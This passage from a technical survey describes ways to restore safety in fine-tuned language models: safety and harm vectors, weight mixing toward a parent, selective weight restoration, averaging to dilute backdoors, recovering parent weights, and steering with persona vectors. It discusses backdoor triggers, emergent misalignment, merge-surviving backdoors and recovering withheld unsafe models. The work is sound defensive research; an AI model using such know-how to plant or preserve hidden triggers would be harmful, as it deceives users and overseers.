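Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ENCHTABLE*, designed a method for a defender who has no access to the training data or history, but who does have the model from which the damaged one was fine-tuned and an aligned surrogate with the same architecture. They tested it mostly on models that other people had published on Hugging Face, which is closer to the situation of a company that has downloaded a model it suspects is damaged.

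EnchTable differs from RESTA in how it damages the surrogate and in how much of the vector it adds. During the harmful training, it replaces the surrogate with a linear approximation:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + (θ − θ₀)·∇f(x; θ₀).

Here f is the model's output for input x, θ₀ is the surrogate's original weights, and ∇f gives the effect of a small change in each weight. This version holds those effects fixed, whereas in ordinary training they shift as the weights change. Wu and colleagues hoped this would produce a purer safety vector that interferes less with other skills. They then scaled the vector to a tenth of the length of the damaged model's total change from its parent, and shrank it further in layers where its main directions overlap with those of the fine-tuning.

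The table below gives their results for RESTA and for the version of EnchTable that edits only the attention layers, which they tested on all six models. The first three columns of figures give the percentage of harmful questions that got an unsafe answer, and the last three give scores on the model's own task.

| Damaged model | Unsafe, before | Unsafe, RESTA | Unsafe, EnchTable | Task, before | Task, RESTA | Task, EnchTable |
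|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, code | 80.2 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 67.4 | 61.6 | 63.2 |
| Llama 3, mathematics | 47.1 | 4.2 | 0.9 | 59.7 | 44.3 | 57.8 |
| Llama 3, medicine | 8.3 | 23.3 | 0.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 | 70.1 |
| Llama 3, code (adapter) | 27.3 | 27.6 | 5.1 | 60.1 | 60.1 | 59.5 |
| Qwen 2.5, code | 32.4 | 5.6 | 5.4 | 68.3 | 66.2 | 72.6 |
| Mistral, code | 64.8 | 64.5 | 15.0 | 40.6 | 40.6 | 43.6 |

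RESTA did about as well as EnchTable at reducing unsafe answers in two of the coding models, but it had almost no effect on the Mistral model or the adapter-trained Llama. It nearly tripled the rate of unsafe answers in the medical model and lowered the mathematics model's score by a quarter. EnchTable improved safety in every case, though less completely against prompts written to get around a model's rules. For prompts that misrepresent the user's purpose, it cut the rate of unsafe answers in the code and mathematics models from over 80% to between 25% and 45%.

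The loss of skill has a likely explanation. Training a surrogate on harmful answers changes more than its refusals, so the harm vector contains other things too, like the 0.2 in the three-weight example. Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *LSSF*, tried to filter them out. They put 128 harmful requests, with refusals as the answers, through the aligned model and recorded the output of each layer. They then found the few directions that accounted for most of the variation in those outputs. If the columns of a matrix U hold these directions for one layer, the filtered safety vector for that layer is

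s′ = UUᵀs,

which keeps the part of s that lies along those directions and discards the rest. In the example, a perfect filter would reduce the safety vector from (−0.2, 1, 0) to (0, 1, 0), and the repaired model would be (3, 1, 1). The task skill survives in full, and so does the trigger.

The filter made a large difference in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. After fine-tuning to sort Yahoo Answers questions by topic, the model was 63% accurate and refused only 4% of the requests in AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests. RESTA raised refusals to 33% but cut accuracy to 25%, while LSSF raised refusals to 100% with accuracy at 64%. RESTA did much better on a Qwen model fine-tuned for the same task, raising refusals to 94% while accuracy fell only from 68% to 63%.

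Another experiment by Zhou and colleagues is some evidence that the repaired model doesn't simply refuse everything. They gave the undamaged Llama model extra safety training, which raised its AdvBench refusals from 87% to 98% but cut its score on a set of reasoning problems from 68.3 to 20.0. When they added only the filtered part of that change to the original model, refusals still reached 98% and the reasoning score was 68.5. The filter seems to separate refusing from general ability, at least in this model.

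The last method is for developers who repeatedly fine-tune the same family of models and don't want to build a new repair each time. In *SafeGene*, Wang, Kou and colleagues (2026) train an adapter instead of subtracting one model's weights from another's. The adapter makes a damaged copy of an aligned model behave like the original on harmful requests, and harmless examples in the training data help protect the copy's other abilities. They keep the adapter only in layers that respond more strongly to harmful requests than to harmless ones. To repair another model of the same family, they attach the adapter and use a few safety examples to adjust one number per layer that controls the adapter's strength.

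The SafeGene experiments covered five models from about 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, each fine-tuned for four tasks. The average attack success rate was 32.2% in the aligned models, 39.9% after fine-tuning and 28.4% after repair, while task accuracy stayed at about 90%. The repaired models were therefore slightly safer than the originals, though they still answered more than a quarter of the harmful requests.

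That last figure depends heavily on the judge. For one Qwen model, the main judge counted about 43% of the fine-tuned versions' answers as harmful before the SafeGene repair and 32% after it. A second judge also found an improvement but counted far fewer answers as harmful. In a sample of 2,400 answers, it counted 80 (3%) before the repair and 11 after it.

Adjusting each layer's strength helped little. Leaving every strength at its initial value of 1 raised the rate of harmful responses to one set of requests by only 1.0 to 1.6 percentage points. Someone with a suitable adapter but no safety examples for the new task might therefore do nearly as well without this step.

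### Relatedness and near-linear effects

Subtraction works weight by weight, so the surrogate and the damaged model must have the same architecture. In practice, they should also descend from the same earlier model. Two networks trained separately from random starting points can have the same architecture and similar abilities but use the weight at a given position for different purposes, so subtracting a change measured in one from the other would be close to subtracting noise. Ilharco and colleagues used only models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model. Bhardwaj and colleagues left transfer between models for future work, and SafeGene requires a new adapter for each model family.

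This is the easiest requirement for a repairer to check, because comparing two models' weights takes little compute and can show whether they are related. Establishing the exact parent is harder, and EnchTable needs it to decide how much of the safety vector to add. If a repairer relied on one of the misleading parent labels that Ritch found, the apparent change from fine-tuning would be much too large, and EnchTable would add far too much of the safety vector.

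Subtraction also requires the effects of weight changes to be nearly linear. The repairer learns what the harm vector does by applying it to the surrogate, but then subtracts it from a different set of weights. For a small step, the output of the repaired model is

f(x; θ_damaged − λh) ≈ f(x; θ_damaged) − λh·∇f(x; θ_damaged).

The gradient ∇f in this expression is taken at the damaged model, but the surrogate's training reflected the gradient near the surrogate. If fine-tuning has moved the damaged model far from the surrogate, the two gradients may differ, and the same vector may have a different effect on the damaged model. The approximation also gets worse as λ grows.

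*Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023) tested the linear account on CLIP, a family of models that match images with text. Adding task vectors to linear approximations of the models gave significantly lower accuracy than adding them to the real models, so task arithmetic must rely partly on non-linear effects. But the linear approximations were better than the real models at forgetting a task by subtraction, which is the operation that repair uses. This is partly why EnchTable trains its surrogate in linear form.

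The experiments with EnchTable show how far real models depart from linearity. As more of the safety vector was added, the coding model's unsafe rate fell until the vector was about 12% as long as the fine-tuning change, then began to rise. If effects were linear, it would have kept falling. The repaired model was as safe as an ordinary aligned one only when the vector was between about 10% and 14% of the length of the fine-tuning change. The amount of harmful training given to the surrogate also mattered. With too little, the vector did little for safety and hurt the model's coding. The vector also did little for safety when the surrogate was trained too much, and the surrogate seemed to learn the particular harmful examples rather than a general willingness to comply.

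It is less clear whether the linear training is essential. When Wu and colleagues used it without their scaling, 80.6% of the coding model's answers to harmful questions were unsafe, about the same as with no repair. With scaling alone, 63.7% were unsafe, and with both, 2.9%. But RESTA, which uses neither, reduced the rate to 2.0% on the same model, though it harmed the model's coding somewhat more. So a vector from ordinary training can work well on this model at the right strength. Linear training may mainly make that strength easier to find, and a repairer using either kind of vector should test several strengths.

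RESTA's failure on the medical model is also hard to explain in linear terms. The model was already fairly safe, so a fixed amount of the safety vector might well have been too much. But in the three-weight example, too much of the vector causes excessive refusals, not more unsafe answers. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that parts of a vector can interact in ways that simple linear models don't predict, and that subtracting too much can degrade general abilities. A model changed too much may also lose its ability to recognise or refuse harmful requests.

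### When the surrogate's damage differs from the real damage

The most important assumption is that the surrogate's damage resembles the unknown damage, though the two needn't come from the same data. Bhardwaj and colleagues damaged their surrogate with harmful questions and answers. The models they repaired had lost their refusals through training on harmless instructions, code and mathematics, yet the vector still removed most of the harm. Different ways of losing refusals apparently change the weights similarly enough for the same vector to work. This fits the finding by Zhang, He and colleagues that training on different refusals pushes the weights in nearly the same directions.

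Even so, these are mild tests of the assumption. RESTA, EnchTable, LSSF and SafeGene all learn from surrogates that comply with harmful requests, and their experiments measure how often the repaired models do the same. The match was especially close in LSSF, because its damaged models had also been trained on harmful examples mixed in with their task data.

Bhardwaj and colleagues made their safety vectors with English questions, and the vectors worked less well when the test questions were translated into Vietnamese or Chinese. In the adapter-trained models, plain RESTA reduced unsafe answers from 33.6% to 13.2% in English, from 53.6% to 27.4% in Vietnamese, and from 55.1% to 37.8% in Chinese. The undamaged Llama model also gave unsafe answers more often in Vietnamese (10.2%) and Chinese (15.3%) than in English, but these rates were still well below those of the repaired models.

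Backdoors make the assumption much harder to satisfy. A repairer who knows the trigger or can reconstruct it can still use subtraction. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) describes a method for image models that uses the damaged model as its own surrogate. The repairer strengthens the backdoor by training the model further on images that contain the trigger, then measures how its weights changed. Subtracting that change from the weights the model had before this extra training should weaken the backdoor. The method depends on the hypothesis that one direction in the weights controls the triggered behaviour and nothing else.

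That hypothesis may not hold for language models. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) examines a related repair, which finds the average difference between a model's activations on triggered and ordinary prompts and edits the weights so the model can no longer produce it. This direction overlapped with the ones that govern refusal, and removing it made the models less safe. The paper therefore presents an edit that protects the refusal directions. In the three-weight example, this means the second and third weights are not fully separate, so removing a trigger can also remove some refusal. The repair also requires prompts that contain the trigger.

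A repairer who doesn't know the trigger could plant a different backdoor in a surrogate model, hoping that the two backdoors are alike. Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) tested this defence on CLIP image models in *Backdoor Vectors*. In their scenario, a defender merges ten models by averaging, and one of the ten has a hidden backdoor that makes it misclassify any image with a certain small patch. The defender trains a separate model with a simple backdoor triggered by a white square, then subtracts the weights of a clean model trained on the same task from that model's weights. The defender subtracts the resulting vector from the merged model, without knowing the attacker's patch, data or target.

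The defence partly worked. It reduced the share of triggered images that the merged model misclassified as the attacker intended from 84.0% to 50.7% on one set of images and from 27.3% to 11.1% on another. Accuracy on normal images dropped by about 0.7 percentage points. Subtracting a fifth as much avoided that loss, but the backdoor still succeeded 78.8% of the time on the first set. Against backdoors that an attacker had strengthened in advance, the full defence reduced the success rate from 92.0% to 64.9% on one set of images but only from 99.9% to 99.1% on the other.

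Pawlak and colleagues call the defence assumption-free because it requires no knowledge of the attack, but it does assume that different backdoors change the weights in similar ways. They expect this in their experiments because the attacks exploit weaknesses already present in the shared pretrained model, and the resulting weight changes resemble one another more than those of simpler backdoors do. Merging with the nine clean models also dilutes the backdoor, a benefit that somebody repairing a single downloaded model would not have.

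The paper describes the method as a simple baseline and leaves its use on language models to later work. The triggers in its experiments were all small patches on an image, and the planted behaviour was always a wrong label. In a language model, the trigger might be a word, a date or a writing style, and the behaviour might be anything from an insult to insecure code. There is therefore less reason to expect that subtracting one backdoor would weaken another.

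## Moving the weights back toward an earlier model

A harm vector removes only the kind of damage that the repairer thought to imitate, so the hidden trigger in the three-weight example remained at full strength. A repairer who has an earlier version of the model doesn't need to guess the kind of damage and can move all the weights part of the way back toward that version.

### Mixing the damaged model with a reference

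The simplest way to do this is to take a weighted average of the damaged model and a reference model:

θ_repaired = (1 − α)θ_damaged + αθ_reference.

Setting α to 0 leaves the damaged model as it is, and setting it to 1 replaces it with the reference. Rearranging the formula gives

θ_repaired = θ_damaged − α(θ_damaged − θ_reference),

which is ordinary subtraction, with the whole change since the reference in place of the harm vector. The repairer doesn't need to know which part of that change did the harm, what data caused it, or whether it includes a trigger. The price is that everything useful in the change shrinks by the same proportion.

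In the three-weight example, the aligned model was (1, 1, 0) and the damaged model was (3, 0, 1). Mixing them with α = 0.5 gives (2, 0.5, 0.5). This halves the strength of the trigger, even though the repairer didn't know it existed. But the model also loses half of the skill it gained, and only half of its refusals come back.

Whether a trigger still works at half strength has to be tested. A model usually produces the highest-scoring token, so a planted response can lose much of its strength and still be produced. In *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026), a planted backdoor succeeded 91.67% of the time when the model carrying it was averaged equally with one other model, and never when it was averaged equally with six others.

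Schreiber and Goldstein found that models mastered the task they were trained on before they became misaligned. In most cases, stopping the training early avoided emergent misalignment and kept over 90% of the task performance. A copy saved at that point would therefore be a better repair than a mixture of the first and last versions, since mixing removes skill and damage in equal proportion. But people who publish fine-tuned models rarely publish the intermediate copies.

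Reducing all the weight changes by the same proportion may still affect some behaviours more than others. *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging* (2026) compares how well emergent misalignment and the trained skill survive when a model is merged with others. The merging methods that try to resolve conflicts between the models' weight changes weakened both the most, and weakened the misalignment somewhat more than the skill. This is mildly encouraging for repair, but these methods do not remove the misalignment while preserving the skill.

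### Why points between two models work at all

A language model's output is not a linear function of its weights, so a model halfway between two good ones may not be good. As with subtraction, the two models need a common ancestor, and it helps if fine-tuning hasn't moved their weights far apart.

Researchers averaged model weights long before anyone used the method for repair. Pawlak and colleagues recount that earlier researchers first averaged weights from different points in a single training run, which helped the model generalise. Researchers later averaged separate fine-tunes of one model and got better results, both on data like the training data and on other kinds.

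Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, applied the idea to safety training. They worked mainly with small models trained on an artificial language, in which each input combined an operation with some text to perform it on. Certain combinations counted as unsafe, much as "design" is harmless with "a bicycle" but not with "a bomb". Safety training taught the models to answer unsafe inputs with a special empty token. Jain and colleagues then varied how much of that training's weight change, ΔW, a model contained:

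W(α) = W_before + αΔW.

As predicted, a larger α changed the model's behaviour on unsafe inputs but not on others. Raising α above 1 made the weakest of the safety-trained models more resistant to attacks without hurting its performance on safe inputs. This happened because ΔW acted strongly on the activations that unsafe inputs produced and had almost no effect on those from safe inputs.

This is encouraging for anyone hoping to restore refusals gradually, but the experiment was easier than a real repair. Its two endpoints differed only by safety training, whereas a damaged model and its reference also differ by everything else the model has learned since. The same study found that ΔW barely responded to successful jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training), because the activations they produced resembled those of safe inputs. Moving back to an aligned model also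 restores weaknesses like this one.

### Which model to move toward

The best reference model is usually the aligned model that the damaged one came from. Their weights differ only because of the later training, so moving back doesn't undo anything older.

The base model is easier to identify for some families, but it is a poor choice for restoring refusals. Suppose the base model in the three-weight example is (0, 0, 0). Mixing it equally with the damaged model gives (1.5, 0, 0.5), which has a weaker trigger but still no refusals. If the damaged model had kept some refusals, the mixture would have fewer. A base model could still help against emergent misalignment, but moving toward it also undoes the training that made the model an assistant.

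The third possibility is a sibling, another fine-tune of the same parent. Mixing in a sibling's weights dilutes the damage and adds some of what the sibling learned, good or bad.

The reference model used for mixing has to be related and sound, but it doesn't have to be the true parent. Some of the misleading labels that Ritch found listed the aligned Qwen3-1.7B as the parent when its base model was a far closer match. Mixing such a download equally with the listed parent would keep half of the unknown training and add half of Qwen's own assistant training, which is reasonable to try.

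### Restoring only some of the weights

Mixing uses the same α everywhere. A repairer who could tell which weights carry the damage would do better to choose a separate value for each one:

θ_repaired = θ_damaged − m ⊙ (θ_damaged − θ_reference).

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying weight by weight, and each entry of m lies between 0 (keep the damaged value) and 1 (restore the old one). In the example, m = (0, 1, 1) gives (3, 1, 0), a perfect repair, but the right m is hard to find.

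Yang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Alleviating the Fear of Losing Alignment in LLM Fine-tuning*, find it with harmful requests. Their method compares how the aligned and damaged models represent these requests internally, and restores the weights that account for most of the difference:

1. Put 256 harmful requests through both models. At a layer two-thirds of the way through each model, record the activation at the last token and average it over the requests.
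2. Calculate how a small change in each of the damaged model's weights, up to that layer, would bring its average closer in direction to the aligned model's.
3. Keep only the weights for which the helpful change points toward the aligned model's value. Of these, copy back the 0.2% with the largest effect.
4. Repeat for up to 20 rounds.
5. If the first five rounds cost more than 5% of the model's performance on its own task, start again with a rollback. After each round, this returns 20% of the restored weights to their fine-tuned values, choosing the ones that matter most for representing harmless requests.

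Even 20 rounds restore at most 4% of the weights. The researchers tested the method on 125 models, produced by fine-tuning five aligned models on five tasks with between 0 and 1,500 harmful examples mixed into the training data. On average, the models gave harmful answers to 33.25% of harmful questions before the method was applied and 1.74% after, while task performance fell by about 2.9%. In their comparison, RESTA, the safety-vector method, led to fairly similar rates of harmful answers but badly damaged performance on three of the five tasks.

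The rollback needs examples from the fine-tuning data and a way to score the task, and a repairer without records may have neither. But only 9 of the 125 models needed the rollback, and without it their safety recovered about as well, though their task performance dropped slightly more. The harmful requests are also easy to supply, since 16 worked nearly as well as 256.

A few of the repaired models refused more harmful requests than the original aligned ones. In one of them, made from Google's Gemma 2B, the average activations for harmless and harmful requests had become much more alike (a cosine similarity of 0.97, up from 0.81 in the original). Yang and colleagues suggest that this led the model to reject harmful requests it had previously mistaken for harmless. The same change could equally lead a model to reject harmless requests, which would not show up in scores for writing database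 queries or summarising conversations.

*Safe LoRA* (2024) describes a method that needs no requests or other data, only the weights of the base and aligned models. For each layer, their difference

V = W_aligned − W_base

stands for the directions in which safety training moved the weights. A matrix C, computed from V, projects the fine-tuning change ΔW onto those directions. The method then measures how much the projection alters the change:

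similarity = ⟨ΔW, CΔW⟩ / (‖ΔW‖ ‖CΔW‖).

If the similarity falls below a threshold, the layer gets CΔW in place of ΔW. Otherwise it keeps its fine-tuning unaltered.

In the three-weight example, V is (1, 1, 0) and the fine-tuning change is (2, −1, 1). The part of the change along V is (0.5, 0.5, 0), so the repaired model is (1.5, 1.5, 0). The trigger is gone, though nobody had to look for it, because it lay outside the permitted directions. Three-quarters of the new skill is gone for the same reason.

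Real models can lose skill in the same way. In *Separate the Wheat from the Chaff* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2024), Safe LoRA made a Llama-2 model fine-tuned on mathematics almost perfectly safe on ordinary harmful requests, but its accuracy fell from 43.1% to 22.6%. (The paper prints the same Safe LoRA results for a model fine-tuned on Chinese, so one of the two rows is presumably a copying error.) A coding model's score fell from 19.0% to 11.9%.

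The results also depend on the model. Vishnubhotla and colleagues tried Safe LoRA on four models, choosing among several training settings for each. It made both Llama models safer on most tasks, usually with some loss of accuracy. When the larger Llama was fine-tuned on school mathematics, the safest version cut harmful answers from 6.9% to 2.5%, but accuracy fell from 68% to 50%. The most accurate version cut harmful answers to 3.2% and lost less than a point of accuracy. Safe LoRA improved both safety and accuracy in a small Qwen model fine-tuned on mathematics. But it worsened both in an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned on science questions. Even in that model's safest version, harmful answers rose from 5.7% to 6.6% and accuracy fell by ten points.

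Part of the trouble may be that V reflects all of assistant training, not just safety training. Changing the models used to compute V has had mixed effects. *SafeMERGE* (2025), which merges selected layers with those of a safer model, reports that for Qwen-2 the base model and a version trained on 500 safety examples gave mostly identical projections, but an off-the-shelf instruction-following model was not good enough. A later method, *CSULoRA* (2026), softens the projection by keeping the part of the change that lies fully inside the safety directions and shrinking the rest by degrees instead of discarding it.

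Wu, Lu and colleagues propose a more selective alternative called IRR, for "identify, remove and recalibrate". It uses an earlier model and a harm vector made from 1,000 harmful questions and answers. They first identify the weights that fine-tuning moved in the same direction as the harm vector. From these, they select the weights that matter most for refusing, measured by how strongly each one affects the probability of a refusal in the aligned model. They reset the selected weights to their earlier values, then slightly adjust the remaining weights to make up for lost task performance.

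On the mathematics model, IRR raised the share of harmless responses to harmful requests from 80.1% to 99.6%, while accuracy fell only from 43.1% to 42.9%. IRR also preserved the coding model's score, while RESTA lowered it by about four points. IRR was less clearly ahead against jailbreaks. For the model fine-tuned on Chinese, RESTA produced harmless responses 88.9% of the time and IRR 85.3%, though RESTA reduced the model's Chinese ability more.

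When the researchers removed parts of the method, the model lost much more skill if they chose the weights at random or ignored the direction in which the weights had moved. Leaving out the final recalibration had only a minor effect. So most of the benefit comes from restoring the right weights, and a repairer short of time could probably skip the recalibration.

*Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues, 2025) begins by comparing how poorly models predict various texts before and after fine-tuning. For harmful requests, the two versions' scores were strongly correlated in all six models compared (0.77 or higher). For ordinary instructions, the correlations were 0.55 at most and often near zero. The paper concludes that fine-tuning leaves safety behaviour in place but shifts it to a less influential region of the weights. The correlation is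 weaker evidence than it sounds, because a model that has stopped refusing could still predict the same harmful texts well and the same ones poorly.

Their repair makes harmful examples less likely while protecting performance on a set of useful ones. The basic step is

Δθ = H⁻¹∇L_harm,

where ∇L_harm is the direction that most quickly raises the model's error on the harmful examples. H describes how sharply the error on the useful examples curves as the weights change. Multiplying by its inverse steers the step toward changes that the useful examples hardly register. The protection is important because simply training a model to make bad text less likely can wreck it, as happened to GPT-2 in the experiments of Ilharco and colleagues.

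After the repair, a Llama 3.1 model gave harmful responses to 3.0% of a set of harmful requests, compared with 11.0% for Safe LoRA. Both methods reached 0% on Llama-2. The repair is meant to restore the model's earlier behaviour, but its formula doesn't use the earlier weights, so someone who has examples of both kinds but no reference model could try it.

Other recent proposals transfer something narrower than a set of weights. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) takes the direction in the aligned model's activations that governs refusal and writes it into the damaged model's weights. *You Snooze, You Lose* (2026) describes a separate network that learns to convert the weights of unsafe adapters into those of safe ones. Once trained, the network can correct a new adapter without access to the adapter's training data, if the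 new damage resembles the damage it learned from.

Plain mixing is wasteful, but it weakens damage that nobody knows to look for. Restoring only selected weights can miss such damage. Yang and colleagues' method and IRR both use ordinary harmful requests to find the weights to restore. In the three-weight example, such requests would identify the second weight but not the third, so the repaired model would be (3, 1, 1), with its trigger intact.

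### Diluting a backdoor with other models

If a repairer has no sound parent but can find several siblings, averaging them all may weaken a backdoor that only one of them has. Arora, He and colleagues (2024), in *Here's a Free Lunch*, tested this with the equal average

θ_merged = (θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θₙ)/n.

Most of the experiments used BERT, a small language model from 2018, fine-tuned to label film reviews as positive or negative. Each backdoor made the model label a positive review as negative when the review contained a trigger. The table gives the percentage of triggered reviews that the model labelled wrongly. A clean model also makes some of these mistakes, so its figures in the last column are roughly the best a repair could achieve.

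| Trigger | Backdoored model | Averaged with one clean model | Average of all five backdoored models | Clean model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 100.0 | 59.3 | 17.3 | 8.6 |
| An inserted sentence | 100.0 | 34.7 | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| A sentence structure | 95.7 | 38.5 | 20.6 | 16.8 |
| Substituted synonyms | 97.9 | 66.1 | 37.2 | 21.5 |
| Words typical of one label | 81.5 | 58.0 | 48.6 | 41.4 |

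The third column shows that a trigger at half strength still works between a third and two-thirds of the time. More surprisingly, the fourth column shows that averaging five compromised models, with no clean one among them, worked better than averaging one compromised model with a clean one. Each backdoor had a different trigger, so each made up only a fifth of the average. Accuracy on normal reviews stayed at about 93%.

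Accuracy held up so well because all the models had learned the same task. Averaging weakens what only one model learned and keeps what they all learned. This helps when the models share a skill and only one has a backdoor, but averaging also preserves damage they share. If two of the five models had contained the same backdoor, perhaps because their makers used the same poisoned dataset, it would have been twice as strong in the average. Siblings may also have all stopped refusing, since fine-tuning on harmless data often causes this, and averaging them is then unlikely to restore refusals.

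Averaging dilutes a backdoor less reliably when the clean models have a different training history. When Arora and colleagues averaged the model triggered by rare words with one clean model trained on another set of film reviews, the backdoor still worked 99.5% of the time. It worked 78.0% of the time with a clean model trained on Amazon reviews, and 13.1% of the time with three clean models trained on different review sets. The length of training also matters. A backdoored model trained for nine passes through its data moved further from the shared starting point than a clean one trained for three, and the backdoor still worked on 67.3% of triggered reviews after the two were averaged.

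The method also worked on Llama-2 and Mistral models with seven billion parameters, but mainly on the same sort of labelling task. It requires models with the same architecture and, according to Arora and colleagues, the same kind of output. A company with a general-purpose assistant would have to find several other models that started from the same earlier model and have the same particular skills. Otherwise, averaging five models would keep only a fifth of whatever its own model alone had learned.

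Each extra model merged in also adds risk. *From Parameters to Feature Space* (2026) points out that an attacker can put a backdoor into a merged model by contributing just one compromised component, without controlling the merging. The paper adds that removing such a backdoor tends to reduce ordinary performance, because the weights that produce it are hard to separate from those used for the task. Someone who merges in strangers' models to weaken a suspected backdoor might end up with several weak backdoors, or with a strong one designed to survive merging.

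### Recovering an earlier model from its descendants

Sometimes the parent is unavailable because its developer withdrew it or never published it. *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* (Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen, 2024) shows that several models fine-tuned from the same parent with LoRA can be enough to reconstruct the parent's weights. The paper presents this as an attack, since it can recover an unsafe model that a developer meant to keep private, but someone repairing a model could use it to obtain a reference.

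Each descendant's table of weights is the parent's table plus a change that LoRA keeps simple:

W′ᵢ = W + Mᵢ, where the rank of Mᵢ is at most r.

Only the W′ᵢ are known. The method first estimates W as their average. It then subtracts this estimate from each descendant and takes the closest table of rank r to the difference as an estimate of Mᵢ. Subtracting these from the descendants and averaging again gives a better estimate of W, and the process repeats until the estimates settle. The method works without training data and without running the model. For the seven-billion-parameter model Mistral-7B, it took less than five minutes on a cluster of desktop graphics cards.

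Horwitz and colleagues recovered the weights of Mistral-7B almost exactly from 12 descendants trained by supervised fine-tuning. They did the same for the parent of a set of models trained by direct preference optimisation, using 8 descendants. Image models needed only five. In the supervised fine-tuning case, the typical squared error was around ten million times smaller than that from averaging the descendants' weights, which does badly because the changes from fine-tuning don't cancel out.

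The repairer doesn't need to know the rank each descendant's maker used. Horwitz and colleagues worked out the ranks correctly in hundreds of tests by comparing every pair of descendants, because the difference between two descendants has a rank of at most the sum of their individual ranks. They used the same comparison to spot a descendant of Stable Diffusion 1.4, an image model, among descendants of version 1.5, because the difference between models with different parents is not low-rank.

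These conditions are fairly strict. The descendants must share a parent, and each must have been made with LoRA or something equally simple in structure. Horwitz and colleagues call full fine-tuning probably the hardest case and leave it open. Compression would also be a problem, because rounding each weight separately adds a difference that isn't low-rank. But the damaged model can have any kind of fine-tuning, because the repairer can reconstruct the parent from the damaged model's siblings alone.

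The method recovers the model from just before the descendants diverged. If their makers all started from an aligned model, the repairer gets that model back. But if the LoRA training was itself the safety training, as in the experiment with direct preference optimisation, the recovered model lacks that training.

### Damage older than the reference

None of these methods can repair a flaw that the damaged model shares with its reference. Suppose the aligned model in the three-weight example already had the trigger, so its weights were (1, 1, 1) and the damaged model's were (3, 0, 1). The difference between them is (2, −1, 0), so no value of α changes the third weight. Selective methods can't restore it either, because neither model has a clean value to copy.

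The repair can even strengthen the old trigger. Later training might have weakened it by accident, leaving the damaged model at (3, 0, 0.6). Mixing that model equally with the reference gives (2, 0.5, 0.8), which restores some of the refusals but raises the trigger from 0.6 to 0.8.

Such a fault can arise without anyone planting it. Pawlak and colleagues cite research showing that pretrained models can have inherent triggers, which are natural weaknesses that act like backdoors. Every descendant may inherit them, in which case averaging siblings wouldn't dilute them, and a parent reconstructed from those siblings would have them too.

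Models from a different family are less likely to share the fault, but a repairer can't average their weights with the damaged model's and could only train the damaged model to imitate their answers. An ancestor from before the fault appeared would be a better reference because its weights can be averaged. But if the fault entered during assistant training, that ancestor is the base model, which doesn't have the refusals a repairer would want to restore.

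## Steering the model's activations

Steering changes a model's activations while it runs. The repairer looks for a pattern in the activations that accompanies bad answers, then weakens that pattern as the model writes. This requires the damaged model's weights and either examples of the fault or a description of it, but not the training data, the training method or the parent model. Because steering doesn't compare models, it can be tried on a fault that every available model shares, which repairs that compare weights can't find.

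Steering does not change the model's weights, so the repairer can adjust the repair or switch it off at any time. But anyone who copies the weights without the steering code gets the damaged model.

### Finding a direction and removing it

Let h be the activation at one layer for one token, a list of several thousand numbers. The repairer collects some bad answers and some good ones, runs the model over both sets, and averages the activations in each. The difference between the two averages is the steering vector:

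v = μ_bad − μ_good.

Dividing v by its length gives d, a vector of length 1 in the same direction. The score h·d measures how far the activation h lies along that direction, and is computed by multiplying the matching entries of h and d and adding the results.

One way to weaken the fault is to subtract a multiple of the vector from every activation:

h′ = h − αv.

Another is to project the direction out, which removes whatever the activation contains along it:

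h′ = h − (h·d)d.

Suppose each activation in a toy model is only two numbers. The activations average (4, 5) in bad answers and (1, 1) in good ones, so the difference v is (3, 4), and the unit vector d in the same direction is (0.6, 0.8). An activation's score is its dot product with d, which averages 6.4 in bad answers and 1.4 in good ones. A token in one bad answer has the activation (5, 5), which scores 7. Subtracting v gives (2, 1), which scores 2 and is close to the average for good answers. Projecting out d gives (0.8, −0.6), which scores 0.

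Steering can cause problems for tokens that were already fine. Subtracting v from (1, 1) gives (−2, −3), which scores −3.6, a value the later layers may never have received in training. Projection changes the same token less, to (0.16, −0.12), but it still removes the score of 1.4 that good answers normally have. Both operations also change both numbers, so if the first number also carried something useful, such as the subject of the answer, steering would disturb it.

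### Persona vectors

A repairer who has seen only a few alarming answers may not have enough examples to average. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes an automated method that starts from the name of a trait, such as "evil", and a description of it in ordinary language. *Neural Transparency* (2025) sets out a version of the procedure for a small Llama model:

1. Write pairs of instructions, one telling the model to show the trait and the other telling it to show the opposite, along with situations in which the difference would matter.
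2. Have the model respond to each situation under both instructions.
3. Have a judge score how strongly each answer shows the trait. Keep answers to the first instruction that score above 50 and answers to the second that score below 50.
4. Average the activations over all the tokens of each remaining answer, separately for every layer. Then subtract the average for the opposite trait from the average for the trait.

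Anthropic tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, mainly with vectors for evil, sycophancy (insincere flattery) and hallucination (making up facts). Adding a vector to the activations brought out the matching trait, which is evidence that the vector affects the trait and isn't merely correlated with it. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on several harmful datasets. Training on one that contained wrong answers to mathematics problems made a model more evil, more sycophantic and more prone to hallucination.

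Steering against the vectors after this training reversed the changes in character, but it also reduced the models' general ability, as measured by MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. So a vector obtained by telling a model to misbehave can counteract misbehaviour that the model learned from data.

Steering did much less damage when Anthropic added the evil vector during the harmful fine-tuning instead of subtracting it afterwards. Because the vector already made the bad answers more likely, training needed to change the weights less to produce them. After the steering stopped, the models mostly kept their good behaviour, with little or no loss on MMLU.

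This comparison favours prevention over repair, but someone who downloads a damaged model is too late to prevent the damage. They could still use the method to protect the model during further fine-tuning on data they don't trust. Persona vectors can also help with diagnosis. A repairer who has a reference model can run the same prompts through both models and see which traits score higher in the damaged one.

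### A misalignment direction that several models share

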